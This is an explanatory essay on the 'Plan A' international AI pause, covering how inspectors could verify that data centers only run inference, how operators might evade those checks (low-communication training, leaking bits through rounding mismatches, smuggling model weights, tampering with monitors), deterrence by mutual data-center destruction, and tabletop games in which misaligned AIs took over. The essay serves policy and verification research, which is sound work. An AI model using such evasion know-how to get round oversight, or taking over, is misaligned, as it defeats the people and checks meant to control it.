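One defender of the plan, commenting under the launch post, thinks this is unlikely because about 90 percent of algorithmic progress depends on scale. Some improvements make a huge training run much more efficient but hardly help a small one. If most progress is like this, a university with a few hundred chips can't get similar results by copying the best laboratories' methods.

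This argument is fairly reassuring about universities and hobbyists, but less so about a government with 500,000 hidden chips. A project that size would be several times as large as xAI's Memphis cluster, which is large enough to use many of the algorithms that depend on scale. The 90 percent figure also describes improvements to the kind of AI companies build today. Byrnes expects the breakthrough to come from a different kind, so past improvements to today's AI don't rule it out.

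Training could become much cheaper even without a breakthrough. A reader of the launch post estimates that hardware and software each tend to get 100 to 1,000 times more efficient per decade. At those rates combined, a training run that costs $1 billion would cost between $1 million and $10 million five years later.

A secret project that couldn't get new chips could improve only through better software. At the reader's rates, its software would become about 10 to 32 times more efficient in five years. Its 500,000 hidden chips could then do the work of 5 to 16 million chips running the original software. The high end of that range exceeds the leading laboratory's 15 million. If regulators halved the pace of software progress, the same gains would take ten years.

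These rates are one reader's rule of thumb, and Plan A is designed to slow software progress. But the rates still show why the plan can't rely only on counting chips. To keep the secret project more than a decade away from superintelligence, governments have to find nearly all the chips and also keep software from improving at close to its usual pace.

Another reader proposes using the amount of compute that frontier AI needs as the plan's main tripwire. Total research transparency would make this fairly easy to measure. If the amount fell steadily, governments could require owners of smaller numbers of chips to declare them. If a breakthrough made it fall suddenly, they might not have time to find those chips before somebody used them.

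## How could inspectors tell that a data center is not training new models?

During the first pause, Plan A relies on inference-only verification, meaning technical checks that a data center is running existing models and not training new ones. Inspectors could limit the connections between groups of chips, make companies wipe the chips' memory, or record the chips' traffic and recalculate samples of it. They could also ask for zero-knowledge proofs, which let a company prove that it did a calculation correctly without revealing the data.

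A simpler approach would be to read the code. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that inspectors who could see enough of it would know whether a workload was allowed. But they would also need evidence that the chips were running that code. Total research transparency would make most of the training code public, but companies would still need to protect model weights and customers' conversations.

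### Why training looks different from outside

A large model doesn't fit on one chip, so companies spread it across a group of chips, often a single rack (a cabinet that may hold 72 chips). To train a model quickly, they run copies of it on many racks and give each copy different data. After each step, every rack calculates how the weights should change, and the racks combine their results so that all the copies stay identical. Each rack's update is about as large as the model.

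Inference involves much less traffic between racks than training does. A rack receives a customer's text and sends text back without needing data from the racks next to it.

*De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) measured this difference on two machines with two Nvidia A100 chips each. It also estimated the traffic for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights).

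| Workload | Traffic between machines or racks |
|---|---|
| Answering text requests (measured) | About 10 kB per second |
| Generating images (measured peak) | About 700 kB per second |
| Ordinary training (measured) | 1 to 3 GB per second |
| Running DeepSeek-R1 on 72 chips (estimated) | About 1.4 MB per second |
| Training DeepSeek-R1 (estimated) | About 260 GB per second |

In both the experiment and the estimate, training moves roughly 100,000 times as much data as answering text requests. An experiment on four chips is weak evidence about a data center with hundreds of thousands, but the gap arises because training updates are as large as the model while text is tiny, which is true at any scale.

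Reinforcement learning is harder to classify. A model attempts many tasks, software grades the attempts, and the company uses the grades to improve the model. Most of the computing goes into the attempts, which are ordinary inference, so a data center could do a large part of the training without much of the traffic that training usually produces. Sarbakysh and Moskvin leave open whether connection limits would prevent this.

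The checks only have to slow training enough that a cheater would do as well with hidden chips. A self-described non-expert who reviewed Plan A's verification proposals aimed for a 1,000-fold slowdown, because Plan A's most optimistic estimate leaves 0.1 percent of the world's computing power unmonitored. Its median estimate is closer to 0.75 percent, and by the same reasoning a slowdown of about 130-fold would be enough.

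### Limiting the connections between racks

Racks in an AI data center usually connect to two networks. A very fast one carries updates during training, and a slower one carries customers' requests and the answers. Plan A would physically remove the fast network. The slower network is often fast enough to carry updates too, so inspectors would also have to limit its speed.

Suppose the limit is 10 MB per second for each rack. With one byte per parameter, an update to a trillion-parameter model is 1 TB, or 1 million MB. Sending it would take

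1,000,000 MB ÷ 10 MB per second = 100,000 seconds,

or about 28 hours. In ordinary training, racks exchange updates roughly every ten seconds, so the limit would slow training about 10,000-fold. A rack running DeepSeek-R1 would use only about a seventh of its allowance.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate that engineers could deploy simple software monitors in a couple of person-weeks. Inspectors would see how much data moved but not what it contained, and companies could keep the data encrypted.

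One practical problem is that loading a trillion-parameter model onto a rack would also take 28 hours under the limit. Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest allowing rare bursts of traffic, or loading the weights only after a server that the inspectors trust has checked them.

Some training methods pose a greater difficulty because they exchange updates much less often. Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested one of these methods, DiLoCo. It cut total traffic from more than 10 TB to about 100 GB, but the remaining updates arrived in bursts of 150 to 200 MB per second. The monitor easily detected them because its alarm threshold was 1 MB per second.

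The Plan A reviewer was less reassured, calculating that a limit of 10 MB per second might slow the training of a trillion-parameter model only about tenfold, far short of either target. The reviewer extrapolated from a 72-billion-parameter model that a group had trained with very little communication. That training used only 20 copies of the model, whereas a frontier data center would need thousands, and nobody knows how well the method works at that scale. The size of the slowdown is currently uncertain by a factor of hundreds.

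Video could also force inspectors to raise the limit. In the four-chip test, generating short videos used less traffic than generating images, because each video needed so much computing. A member of the Plan A team is more concerned about incoming video, since AIs that operate computers or robots may need to process a lot of it. A higher allowance for incoming video would also leave room for more model updates.

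Sarbakysh and Moskvin's monitor ran on the data center's own machines, so a dishonest operator could have falsified its readings. A treaty between rivals would need separate equipment that enforced the limit. Sarbakysh and Moskvin report that the engineering firm Amodo Design has built a prototype of such equipment for individual trays of chips.

### Wiping the memory

Even a slow connection can deliver a whole update given enough time. Under Plan A, operators would therefore regularly erase each rack's memory and reload only approved software and model weights, destroying any progress toward a new model. At 10 MB per second, a rack can receive 864 GB in a day, so a daily wipe would erase a 1 TB update before it finished arriving.

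To check a computer's report that its memory is empty, inspectors choose a starting number, from which the computer generates enough random-looking data to fill its memory. They then ask for the contents of randomly chosen locations and allow only a very short time for each answer. A computer that had kept something else in its memory would have to recalculate the missing data and couldn't do so in time.

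Amodo Design's *Memory Wipes* describes early tests on a Raspberry Pi, a small hobby computer, and on a server with Nvidia's H200 chips. From these tests, the company estimates that wiping a tray of Nvidia's newer GB200 system would take about 43 minutes without its disks and more than 24 hours with them.

The 24-hour figure comes from a test of a single 1 TB drive. Its advertised write speed was 4,000 MB per second, but it averaged about 160 and took an hour and 35 minutes to fill. At that speed, filling 15 TB would take about a day. Writing to several drives in parallel would be faster, and Amodo Design plans to test this.

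It is also unclear how much memory would survive a wipe. Amodo Design expects to get the total below 1 GiB (about a gigabyte) by using a stripped-down operating system. The Plan A reviewer read the company's figures differently and concluded that a full rack would keep about 110 TB, enough for about 110 copies of a trillion-parameter model. Most of that would be in parts of the rack's disks that ordinary software can't reach.

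A member of the Plan A team suggests keeping disks out of the racks. This would avoid most of the leftover storage and shorten the wipe to about 43 minutes. A daily wipe would take up about 3 percent of each rack's working time.

Much more frequent wipes would be harder to manage. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* considers wiping memory every few minutes, so that new versions of a model are erased before operators finish copying them to the machines that run them. A wipe that takes 43 minutes is far too slow for that. The essay estimates that such frequent wipes, together with other strict measures, could probably delay AI progress by at least a year if governments acted early enough.

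The reviewer asked why a rack's memory matters if inspectors verify everything that leaves the rack. The team member replied that memory wipes are a backup, in case spare chips are doing unapproved work and a little of it gets past the other checks. The wipes also reveal almost nothing, because inspectors see only the random data they asked for.

### Recording traffic and replaying samples

A speed limit applies to all data, whether it is an answer for a customer or part of a new model. To tell these apart, inspectors could use network taps, which copy the traffic on a cable. Each tap would turn the traffic into hashes, short fingerprints that change if anybody alters the data. Inspectors would receive only the hashes, and the operator would keep the original data.

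Later, the inspectors would pick some hashes at random and ask for the data behind them. A separate replay server would run the approved model on the recorded requests and compare its answers with the recorded ones. If the operator couldn't supply the data, or the answers didn't match, the inspectors would investigate.

Inspectors wouldn't need to check much of the traffic. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, gives the standard formula. If a fraction *p* of the calculations break the rules and inspectors check *n* of them at random, the chance of catching at least one is

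1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

With 300 checks, inspectors have a 95 percent chance of detecting a violation that affects 1 percent of the calculations. With 3,000 checks, they have the same chance of detecting one that affects 0.1 percent. The number of checks needed does not depend on the size of the data center.

Suppose the replay server has 1 percent of the data center's computing power and uses ten times as much computation to repeat each calculation as the original chips did. It could recheck one calculation in a thousand, so a cheater could expect to run about a thousand forbidden calculations before being caught. That should be far too few to train a frontier model, as long as the rules also limit the size of each calculation.

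The taps themselves should be affordable. Cankaya estimates in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that tapping only the connections to the outside world would add less than 0.01 percent to a data center's upfront cost. Traffic between machines inside the building is much heavier, so taps there would probably need a gradual rollout.

Hashing traffic fast enough is a harder engineering problem. Amodo Design's *Network Traffic Hashing* tested whether a server could hash everything on a link carrying 400 billion bits per second. A good server kept up when data arrived in packets of 1,500 bytes or more, but fell behind when the packets were much smaller. A specialized network processor reached only about 162 billion bits per second. Some AI data centers already use links twice as fast as the one in the test, and links four times as fast are arriving this year. The design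 would also need one of these bulky servers for every link.

#### Getting the same answer twice

Replay works best if the same request always produces exactly the same answer. AI chips round numbers as they calculate, so adding the same numbers in a different order can slightly change the result. If inspectors tolerate small mismatches, a cheating operator can hide a little information in them.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) estimates this gap at about 0.1 bits per token, where a token is a word or part of a word. A data center with 200,000 chips might produce 400 million tokens a second, so up to 40 million bits a second could slip through. That is enough to smuggle out a 1 TB model in less than three days.

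The same gap is much less useful for training across many racks. A rack of 72 chips with its own tap could leak only about 1.8 kB per second. At that rate, a full update for a trillion-parameter model would take more than 17 years to send. So fairly rough replay could stop racks from training together, but stopping anyone from smuggling out a finished model would require almost exact replay.

Exact replay looks achievable. The AI company Thinking Machines has reported that making its calculations reproducible reduces performance by about 5 percent, and DeepSeek describes its own overhead as minimal. Cankaya thinks companies may be able to avoid any slowdown by recording a few details, such as the software version and how many requests the chips processed together. A Plan A team member cautions that the performance loss could be larger for the systems OpenAI and Anthropic use.

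#### What does a match prove?

According to *AI 2040: Plan A*, replay checks that the data packets leaving a rack are correct. A training program can also pass this check, since running it again can give the same output. Inspectors would still have to read the program to decide whether it was training a model, which could be difficult if someone had written it to be confusing.

A Plan A team member replied that inspectors would keep a list of approved inference programs and model weights. They would only have to check that the replayed program was on the list, not work out what an unfamiliar program did. This seems like a good answer for the first pause. It also means a company would need approval for even a small change to the software it uses to serve customers.

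### Whose computer should do the checking?

The replay server needs a copy of the model and access to some customers' requests. If the inspectors' country built the server, the company would worry that it was sending secrets to that country. If the company built it, the inspectors would worry that it would report a match regardless of what the chips had done.

Restricting the server's connections would protect the model weights. Cankaya thinks shielding and jamming could limit hidden signals to around 1,000 bits per second, although eliminating them would be much harder. At that rate, a 1 TB model (8 trillion bits) would take about 250 years to leak.

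Smaller secrets would leak much faster. A 10-kilobyte description of a new algorithm would take 80 seconds to leak, and a sensitive message from a customer might take less.

The reviewer thinks these trust problems are "quite bad." A Plan A team member agrees they could be serious, but expects them to matter less under total research transparency, because companies would publish their algorithms anyway. Publishing algorithms wouldn't protect customers' conversations, though, which a government might want to read.

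#### Could both sides trust the same chip?

Some AI chips can already produce evidence of which program they are running. According to a summary of *AViD Workshop 2026*, a meeting of verification researchers, relying on this evidence means trusting the company that designed the chip and manages its secret keys. China would have to trust that Nvidia wasn't helping an American data center forge its records. Current versions of the technology also offer limited protection against physical attacks and generally can't handle the largest models.

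*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes adding a second processor that would issue a "receipt" for the data an AI chip had processed. If the design were secure enough, governments might not need to know where chips with the new processor were, which would remove much of the work of hunting for them. The reviewer has seen little progress on the idea since researchers proposed it.

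Proving that a chip contains no hidden flaw is very difficult. Cankaya cites researchers who sabotaged a chip by changing the chemical makeup of its silicon, without adding parts or altering its layout. Nuclear arms inspectors have faced the same problem for three decades and have built electronics that both sides trust only for extremely simple tasks.

#### Checking without a shared chip

Cankaya's alternative is to put at least three small groups of computers in a sealed area inside the data center: one that the operator trusts, one that the inspectors trust and one from a third party. All of them would receive the same data and run the same check, and no result would leave the sealed area until their answers matched.

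Glass-fiber splitters would send an identical copy of the data to each computer. The splitters contain no software or electronics, so both sides could examine them under a microscope. The operator would also receive a copy of everything sent to the inspectors and could check that it contained only the agreed result.

Cankaya and colleagues apply the same principle to network taps. Their device would sit where a data center connects to the outside world and use random numbers to remove hidden messages from the technical labels on each packet. Both sides would help generate those numbers, so neither could control the result. They expect a demonstration to take a small team of engineers a few months. So far they have a design and a software simulation that handled about 39 million bits per second, compared with 100 billion on a typical data center link.

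Inspectors might still need the operator's type of chip to reproduce its calculations exactly. In *Catching misreporting about ML hardware use, Part III*, Cankaya acknowledges that using a suspect's technology to catch the suspect's lies "seems fallible." He suggests isolating the borrowed chips and giving them only the recorded request, so that a rigged chip can't copy the answer the operator claims to have produced. The inspectors would then compare the two answers on their own simple computer.

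#### Checking a workload's shape

*Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization* (Reuter et al., 2026) proposes that inspectors check whether a data center's work divides into small, independent pieces. The paper argues that inference naturally divides this way and frontier training can't. With this check, inspectors may not need to see the program itself.

One of the researchers gives the example of a very long request of 1 million tokens, which takes up about 2 MB. Anyone with the approved model, those 2 MB and a modest amount of computing power can reproduce the answer. A training run on 1 trillion tokens, which is small by current standards, uses a million times as much text.

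Dividing the training run into small steps wouldn't make it look like inference. Each step starts from the partly trained model and other data the training method needs. For Kimi K3, a large Chinese model, these would total perhaps 10 to 20 TB, or 5 to 10 million times the size of the long request.

If this works, the company could run the replay on its own computers and keep the program secret. Inspectors would check only the hashes, the size of each piece and the amount of computing it used. The reviewer considers the idea promising but hasn't yet worked out whether it solves the problem.

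### Could mathematics replace trust?

A zero-knowledge proof would let a company show that an approved model had produced a particular answer, without showing inspectors the model's weights. Inspectors could check the proof on any computer, so they wouldn't have to trust the company's chips or run a replay server that might leak. However, generating these proofs takes a lot of computation, which *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) identifies as the main problem for new hardware to solve.

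In the reviewer's small experiments, proving a calculation took more than a million times as long as doing it. The authors of *AI 2040: Plan A* regarded such proofs as too expensive to be practical. The reviewer objected that inspectors need only a few of them. If a data center sets aside 0.1 percent of its computing power for proofs, and each proof costs a million times as much as the original calculation, it can prove

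0.001 ÷ 1,000,000 = 1 in a billion tokens.

A Plan A team member accepted this point, saying he had imagined a proof for every token. But experts then told him that proving one token also requires proving all the text before it. With an average context of 10,000 tokens, the proofs would take about 10,000 times as much computation. The table applies both estimates to a data center that produces 400 million tokens a second.

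| Cost of a proof compared with the original calculation | Tokens checked | Checks per day | Smallest violation that a day of clean checks rules out with 95 percent confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million times | 1 in 1 billion | About 35,000 | About 0.009 percent of tokens |
| 10 billion times | 1 in 10 trillion | 3 or 4 | About 58 percent of tokens |

If the experts are right, a day of proofs would reveal very little. The team member says better methods are coming. The reviewer disputes the overhead, arguing that a company could record the model's intermediate results and prove only the latest step.

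If inspectors check one token in a billion, a cheat could expect to produce about a billion false tokens before they catch one. The reviewer first estimated that this would allow a few gigabytes of unchecked data, but that counted only the text. Each step also produces intermediate results, perhaps 30 kB for a model like Kimi K3, so the reviewer raised the estimate to about 30 TB.

The reviewer still considers this tolerable, because it would be enough for only about 30 full updates to a trillion-parameter model, and a large training run needs many thousands. The data center in the table also produces a billion tokens every 2.5 seconds, so a cheat who falsified everything would soon exceed the limit.

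Cankaya reaches a similarly hopeful conclusion from a test of an existing proof system, zkLLM, which took about 803 seconds on one A100 chip to prove a calculation by a 13-billion-parameter model. At that rate, 100 of a data center's 200,000 chips could produce about 11,000 proofs a day. If none failed, inspectors could be 95 percent confident that less than 0.028 percent of requests had broken the rules. For a model 100 times larger, he estimates that the same assurance would take 1,000 chips, or 0.5 percent of the data center, if the computing needed per proof keeps growing as slowly as it did in the test.

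Proof systems have other weaknesses. They work with whole numbers, while AI chips use rounded decimals, so the two don't always produce the same answer. Bugs in the software have also let people "prove" false statements without anyone noticing. Many experts would need to examine a treaty's proof system before governments relied on it.

### Why inspectors would combine several methods

The four methods compensate for some of each other's weaknesses. Connection limits are crude, but they reduce how much a company can hide from the taps. Wipes stop small leaks from building up into a new model. Unlike connection limits, replay and proofs can show which model produced an answer.

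Cankaya argues that cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of getting caught, multiplied by the loss from getting caught, exceeds the expected gain. He therefore favors several imperfect checks over a search for one perfect check, since inspectors need to catch a cheating government only once. The argument is weaker if the methods fail together. For example, a secret connection between a data center and the outside world would weaken all four, so guards and sensors would have to make sure there wasn't one.

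Inspectors could also measure how much electricity the chips use. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) applies this method to an Nvidia H200 chip, using measurements that include training hidden among ordinary requests. But *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) finds that a data center could still hide a lot of undeclared work if inspectors relied on power readings alone. Inspectors could reduce that amount by rerunning the declared work on their own hardware, so power readings are more useful as an addition to reruns than as a substitute.

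More checks would also mean more false alarms. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a data center with 200,000 chips would have about 96 unexpected hardware failures a day. When a replayed answer doesn't match, the cause could be cheating, a faulty chip or a mistake in the inspectors' software. The deal would quickly collapse if inspectors treated every mismatch as a violation, but dismissing too many as faults would let a cheater pass off violations as faults too. Cankaya wants both sides to agree in advance on how much more a company must reveal each time an investigation escalates, but leaves the procedure for future work.

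The checks would have to change when training resumed, because it would no longer be enough to show that a data center was only doing inference. In a comment on *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute*, Cankaya recommends checking inference first and auditing finished models until researchers have good ways to check training itself. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) argues that mathematical proofs could eventually cover training too.

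Inspectors would also have to work quickly. Forethought warns that if detecting a violation takes several days, an intelligence explosion might already be over. Connection limits act immediately, but replay and proofs examine records afterward. Forethought also expects the checks to become harder to defend once a cheater could use millions of expert-level AIs to search for weaknesses in them. It proposes that companies everywhere build their AIs to refuse such work.

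## What happens if one country breaks the deal?

Plan A is designed so that if either country broke the deal, both would lose the data centers they had built since signing it. This mutually assured compute destruction depends partly on where the data centers are. China puts its new ones in Canada and the United States puts its own in Mongolia, so each country could easily reach the other's. If the deal collapses, each moves to seize the other's data centers. In *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo says he expects the staff to destroy their chips first so that the enemy can't use them.

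Kokotajlo also proposes a technical version. New American chips would run only while they kept receiving coded messages from China, and new Chinese chips would need codes from the United States. Either country could then shut down the other's new chips by no longer sending the codes. Some politicians distrust a mechanism like this because somebody might hack it, while others can't imagine building American data centers in Mongolia. Kokotajlo suggests both requiring the codes and building the data centers.

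The deal could collapse without anyone racing to superintelligence. A country might stop letting outsiders see what its data centers were doing, or a war over Taiwan might end cooperation on everything else. Arms control has failed this way before. Alexander notes in *Introducing Plan A* that New START, a nuclear treaty between the United States and Russia, was suspended in 2023 over tensions around Ukraine and expired in 2026.

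Under Plan A, a country that broke the deal and started racing would have most of the chips it needed destroyed. This threat is meant to remove the reward for breaking the deal. Destroying the chips would also undo the buildout if something went badly wrong. Each country would keep some chips in "cold storage", out of its rival's reach, in amounts that match its computing power before the deal.

Kokotajlo wants the destruction to be expensive enough that nobody would resort to it over a tariff, but without making a world war likely. If China had to fire missiles at data centers in Northern Virginia, just outside Washington, the conflict could easily spread. Taking over buildings in Mongolia would cause great economic damage but perhaps little bloodshed, though he accepts that it could still lead to a war.

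Even if chips were destroyed, people would still have the algorithms and could keep copies of the models. If the deal collapsed in 2037, after AI had matched the top human experts, the US and China might have as much computing power as in 2029 but be only months from superintelligence.

### An older proposal for deterring an AI race

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) had already proposed a related deterrent, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in *Superintelligence Strategy*. If a country makes an aggressive bid to dominate AI, its rivals sabotage the project before it succeeds, with anything from a cyberattack to a strike on a data center. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) defend the idea in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, arguing that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned an AI lead into an insurmountable advantage.

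Both proposals depend on AI needing large, vulnerable machines, and both are named after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which each side could destroy the other. But MAIM doesn't need a treaty, because countries would have their own reasons to threaten sabotage. Plan A begins with a treaty and has each country deliberately make itself vulnerable. A saboteur under MAIM tries to stop one dangerous project and hopes to keep its own, while under Plan A, a government that destroys its rival's data centers has to assume it will lose its own too.

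*AI 2040: Plan A* did not mention MAIM when it came out. Hendrycks complained in a comment on the AI Futures Project's launch post. He called MAIM the more general idea and said about a third of its discussion dealt with verification. He said he had told the team about the omission before publication and that it "would constitute plagiarism in any other context". The team apologized for an oversight and promised to add a footnote.

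### How fast would an intelligence explosion be after a collapse?

A failed deal could leave the world in more danger than before. In Forethought's essay, Davidson compares Plan A to stopping a fire outside a city and then building huge structures out of dry wood to study the fire. If the fire gets in after all, it spreads much faster. The wood stands for the chips that pile up while software progress is paused.

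Davidson estimates that an intelligence explosion would be about 25 times faster if the deal collapsed in 2033 and about 600 times faster if it collapsed in 2040. He puts growth in computing power at 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040, and takes from the AI Futures Project an estimate that each tenfold increase makes the explosion about five times faster. The two tenfold increases by 2033 give 5 × 5 = 25, and the four by 2040 give 5⁴ = 625, which he rounds to 600.

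| When the deal collapses | Computing power compared with 2030 | Speed of an intelligence explosion compared with 2030 | Time needed for an explosion that would have taken a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2033 | 100 times | 25 times | About 15 days |
| 2040 | 10,000 times | About 600 times | About 15 hours |

The fivefold figure is uncertain. Over Larsen's range of 3.5 to 8, the explosion would take 6 to 30 days in 2033 and 2 hours to 2.4 days in 2040.

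The estimate for 2040 extrapolates the rule a long way. If an experiment takes a week, running it on more chips may not speed it up. AI researchers might find ways around many such delays, but probably not all of them within a day. The estimate for 2033 is easier to believe, and Kokotajlo's own guess is similar. He says that a country one year from superintelligence in 2029 might be only a month away in 2033, even without counting any progress it made in the meantime.

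Published algorithms that the Consortium had banned would accumulate along with chips, and a country leaving the deal could start using all of them immediately. More companies and countries would also have enough computing power to attempt an intelligence explosion. Each would have to worry that another might secretly start first and have superintelligence within a week, which would be a reason to start even earlier.

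How much this matters depends on how dangerous AI would have been without the deal. Davidson points out that if an intelligence explosion is already 99 percent likely to kill everyone, making it 100 times faster can't make things much worse. But if the risk of extinction is 10 percent and a chip shortage would have prevented a fast explosion, Plan A could create a new danger. His objection is therefore strongest for people who are fairly optimistic about AI, who also have the least reason to want Plan A.

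An early collapse of the deal looks especially bad. In 2033 the world would have 100 times as many chips as in 2030, but AI would not yet have reached the level of top experts, so most of the safety research that such AIs are meant to do under Plan A would not have been done.

### Could the other country respond in time?

Davidson describes how a country might prepare to break the deal. It would first compromise the monitoring equipment and then secretly begin an intelligence explosion in its licensed data centers. Meanwhile, it would keep copying the improved models and algorithms to a safe place. It would also prepare to defend its data centers and to destroy its rival's as soon as anyone noticed the cheating. Even if the rival then destroyed the cheating country's data centers, that country would start the race to rebuild with much better AI.

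Kokotajlo's answer is total research transparency. Under Plan A, the logs of research data centers would appear online in real time, so rival companies and foreign governments could raise the alarm immediately. With monthly audits, a company could misbehave for a month between visits. Public logs would help a great deal against a company that was openly doing something reckless, but less against a government that had tampered with the equipment producing them.

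One reader of the AI Futures Project's launch post thinks the threat of destruction would deter open violations but not quiet ones. The reader points to the early Cold War, when some people seriously argued for a preventive war against the Soviet nuclear program, but nobody started one. Countries instead tend to interfere with each other in ways that they can deny and that are too small to provoke retaliation. A government could cheat a little for years without doing anything that seemed serious enough to justify destroying the world's data centers.

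A country that detected a serious violation would still have to reach the machines. Forethought warns that the violator could disrupt its rival's military operations, fly in troops to protect the data centers, and disable the shutdown codes beforehand. Davidson suggests keeping American forces away from the country that hosts America's data centers, and applying the same rule to every other country. This would probably gain some time, and would also make preparations to defend the data centers easier to see.

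The deal gets harder to manage with more than two powers. If Europe caught up, it would presumably put some of its data centers within reach of the United States and some within reach of China. The United States could then no longer stop a European intelligence explosion alone, because it would need China to destroy the data centers within China's reach. China and Europe could even start an intelligence explosion together. The United States would therefore have to trust its main rival with its own security, although the deal tries to avoid relying on trust.

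### Would a government destroy its own economy to stop a rival?

Davidson worries most that if one country broke the deal, the other would be able to respond but choose not to. Nuclear deterrence works because neither side wants to attack first and suffer retaliation. That same fear works against Plan A, which needs a country to strike its rival's data centers even though it expects to lose its own.

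If the United States breaks the deal, China can either destroy the American data centers, in which case both countries lose most of their chips, or join the race and keep its own chips. Destroying the data centers wouldn't help China win the race. According to the figures Forethought takes from Plan A, in 2040 the United States has 35 percent of the world's computing power and China has 20 percent. Once only the chips in cold storage are left, the United States has 80 percent and China has 8 percent. China would go from having more than half as much computing power as the United States to a tenth as much.

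Destroying the data centers wouldn't be enough either, because a country that still had its chip factories could quickly replace them, and a country with billions of robots could quickly replace the factories. Plan A therefore puts factories and robots in special economic zones that the rival could also destroy. By the late 2030s, carrying out the threat would mean destroying most of the physical economy. Davidson notes that Nvidia successfully lobbied the American government to lift export controls on its chips, and he expects vastly more pressure against a decision like this.

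A simple calculation shows how frightened a government would have to be. Let *L* be the harm from total catastrophe, *C* the harm from losing the data centers and everything that depends on them, and *p* the chance that the rival's project ends in catastrophe. If destruction would remove the danger completely, a government should choose it when

*p* × *L* > *C*, or *p* > *C* ÷ *L*.

A government that considers the economic loss from acting a tenth as bad as total catastrophe should act once the risk of catastrophe passes 10 percent. If it considers the loss half as bad as catastrophe, it should wait until the risk passes 50 percent. Kokotajlo agrees that this loss would start high and rise as more of the economy came to depend on AI. Over time, governments would therefore need to be more certain of the danger before acting, but would have less time to decide because the stock of chips would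 be growing.

#### Kokotajlo's defense

Kokotajlo considers the high cost of destroying data centers a good thing, because it means governments would probably do it only to stop something they fear even more, such as a rival about to take over the world. He expects them to handle smaller worries with tariffs and other ordinary pressure.

*AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* also describes a case in which the threat would fail. After several years, the United States elects a president who is enthusiastic about AI. Researchers have made real progress on alignment, and some American companies say they can now build superintelligence safely. Other governments aren't convinced, but they aren't frightened enough to wreck the world economy. The United States calls their bluff and goes ahead while everyone else hopes for the best.

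He thinks even this would be much better than today's race. The world would have had several more years to study AI and criticize the companies' safety cases. The other governments would also have judged the AI probably safe and the United States unlikely to use it against them, since otherwise they would have destroyed the data centers.

His defense depends on governments judging the danger correctly. He admits that they might not, and says the team's greatest concern is that regulators will approve something dangerous. Governments could also hold back because they couldn't bear the consequences of acting, or because they were still arguing when the explosion finished. In those cases, their failure to act wouldn't be evidence that the risk was low.

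The team has seen something similar in tabletop exercises, where people play the governments and companies involved. In about ten of these games, the two countries had already agreed in principle to a deal like Plan A. Kokotajlo recalls that in roughly two of them, a new administration lifted the restrictions after a few years, AI advanced very quickly to superintelligence, and misaligned AIs took over. At least one of the games that ended this way used a cruder deal that limited computing power without opening up the research. Ten games are too few to show how often this would happen, but they suggest that a change of president is a realistic way for the deal to end.

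#### Could machines make the decision?

To prevent governments from hesitating, Davidson suggests having highly reliable AI systems bomb the data centers if they detect a violation, without waiting for human approval.

An automatic system would make the threat much more believable, but it would also make mistakes much more dangerous. It would have to distinguish cheating from the 96 or so hardware failures a day that Cankaya and colleagues expect in a large data center. To stop an intelligence explosion within hours, it would have to decide almost immediately, without the week that human inspectors could spend investigating a strange result.

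The shutdown codes might allow a milder penalty. If chips stop when the codes stop, a government could switch off one suspicious data center for a few days and then turn it back on. It would be much more willing to do this than to destroy an economy. But a penalty that is easy to impose and reverse is also easy to use in a trade dispute, which worries Kokotajlo.

### Could the threat cause a crisis of its own?

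*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* describes how radar stations in Siberia, Greenland and Canada support nuclear deterrence by letting each side recognize a missile launch and know that the other can too. A breach of the AI pause would produce no such signal. The author compares detecting one to having a panel of experts, notorious for disagreeing, decide whether somebody has launched the missiles. A country planning to cheat could hope to finish while the experts were still debating.

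Governments might also destroy data centers for reasons unrelated to a dangerous AI project. In the LessWrong post's example, China depends less on AI than the United States does. Beijing could sign the deal, wait for the American economy to become dependent on AI, and then trigger the destruction because America would suffer more. American politicians who foresaw this would oppose signing. Chinese leaders might worry that an unstable American president would use such a quick and bloodless weapon on impulse.

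The United States could also be tempted to start the destruction. It would restore America's ten-to-one advantage in computing power, because of the same split in cold storage that makes destruction unattractive to China. An American government that regretted letting China catch up might look for an excuse to end the deal. China could still have a reason to start the destruction itself, because it might lose less.

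A country that captured its rival's data centers by surprise, before the staff could destroy the machines, would also gain a large share of the world's computing power. The staff would know this, so a rumor of approaching troops could persuade them to destroy everything. The other government might then take the destruction as proof that its rival was preparing for war.

The shutdown codes could cause false alarms too. If a cable broke and the codes stopped arriving, the chips would stop, and their owner might suspect an attack. Engineers could let chips run for a day without a new code, which would give both governments time to fix the cable. But this would also let a country that was cheating keep computing for a day after its rival stopped sending codes. A day would be a small part of an intelligence explosion in 2033, which would take 15 days, but by 2040 the whole explosion would take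 less than a day if Davidson's figure is right.

### Why would Canada and Mongolia accept this?

Canada and Mongolia would host buildings that foreign powers planned to fight over. Friedman objects that the scenario treats the two countries as convenient locations, even though host governments have their own interests and bargaining power. Luisa Rodriguez, who interviewed Kokotajlo, said she might protest quite a lot if she were a Canadian citizen.

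Kokotajlo replies that the plan doesn't depend on these two countries agreeing to host the data centers. If they refused, the United States and China could look for others, and he thinks many would want to host because it would give them power. Mongolia has no AI industry and may fear missing out. In return for hosting, it could ask for a share of the data centers and the right to see what happened inside them.

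A host could also destroy the data centers itself, so the United States and China would have to trust it. They would probably reject a country like North Korea. Kokotajlo expects a lot of squabbling over who gets to destroy what, and says this could make the whole arrangement fall through.

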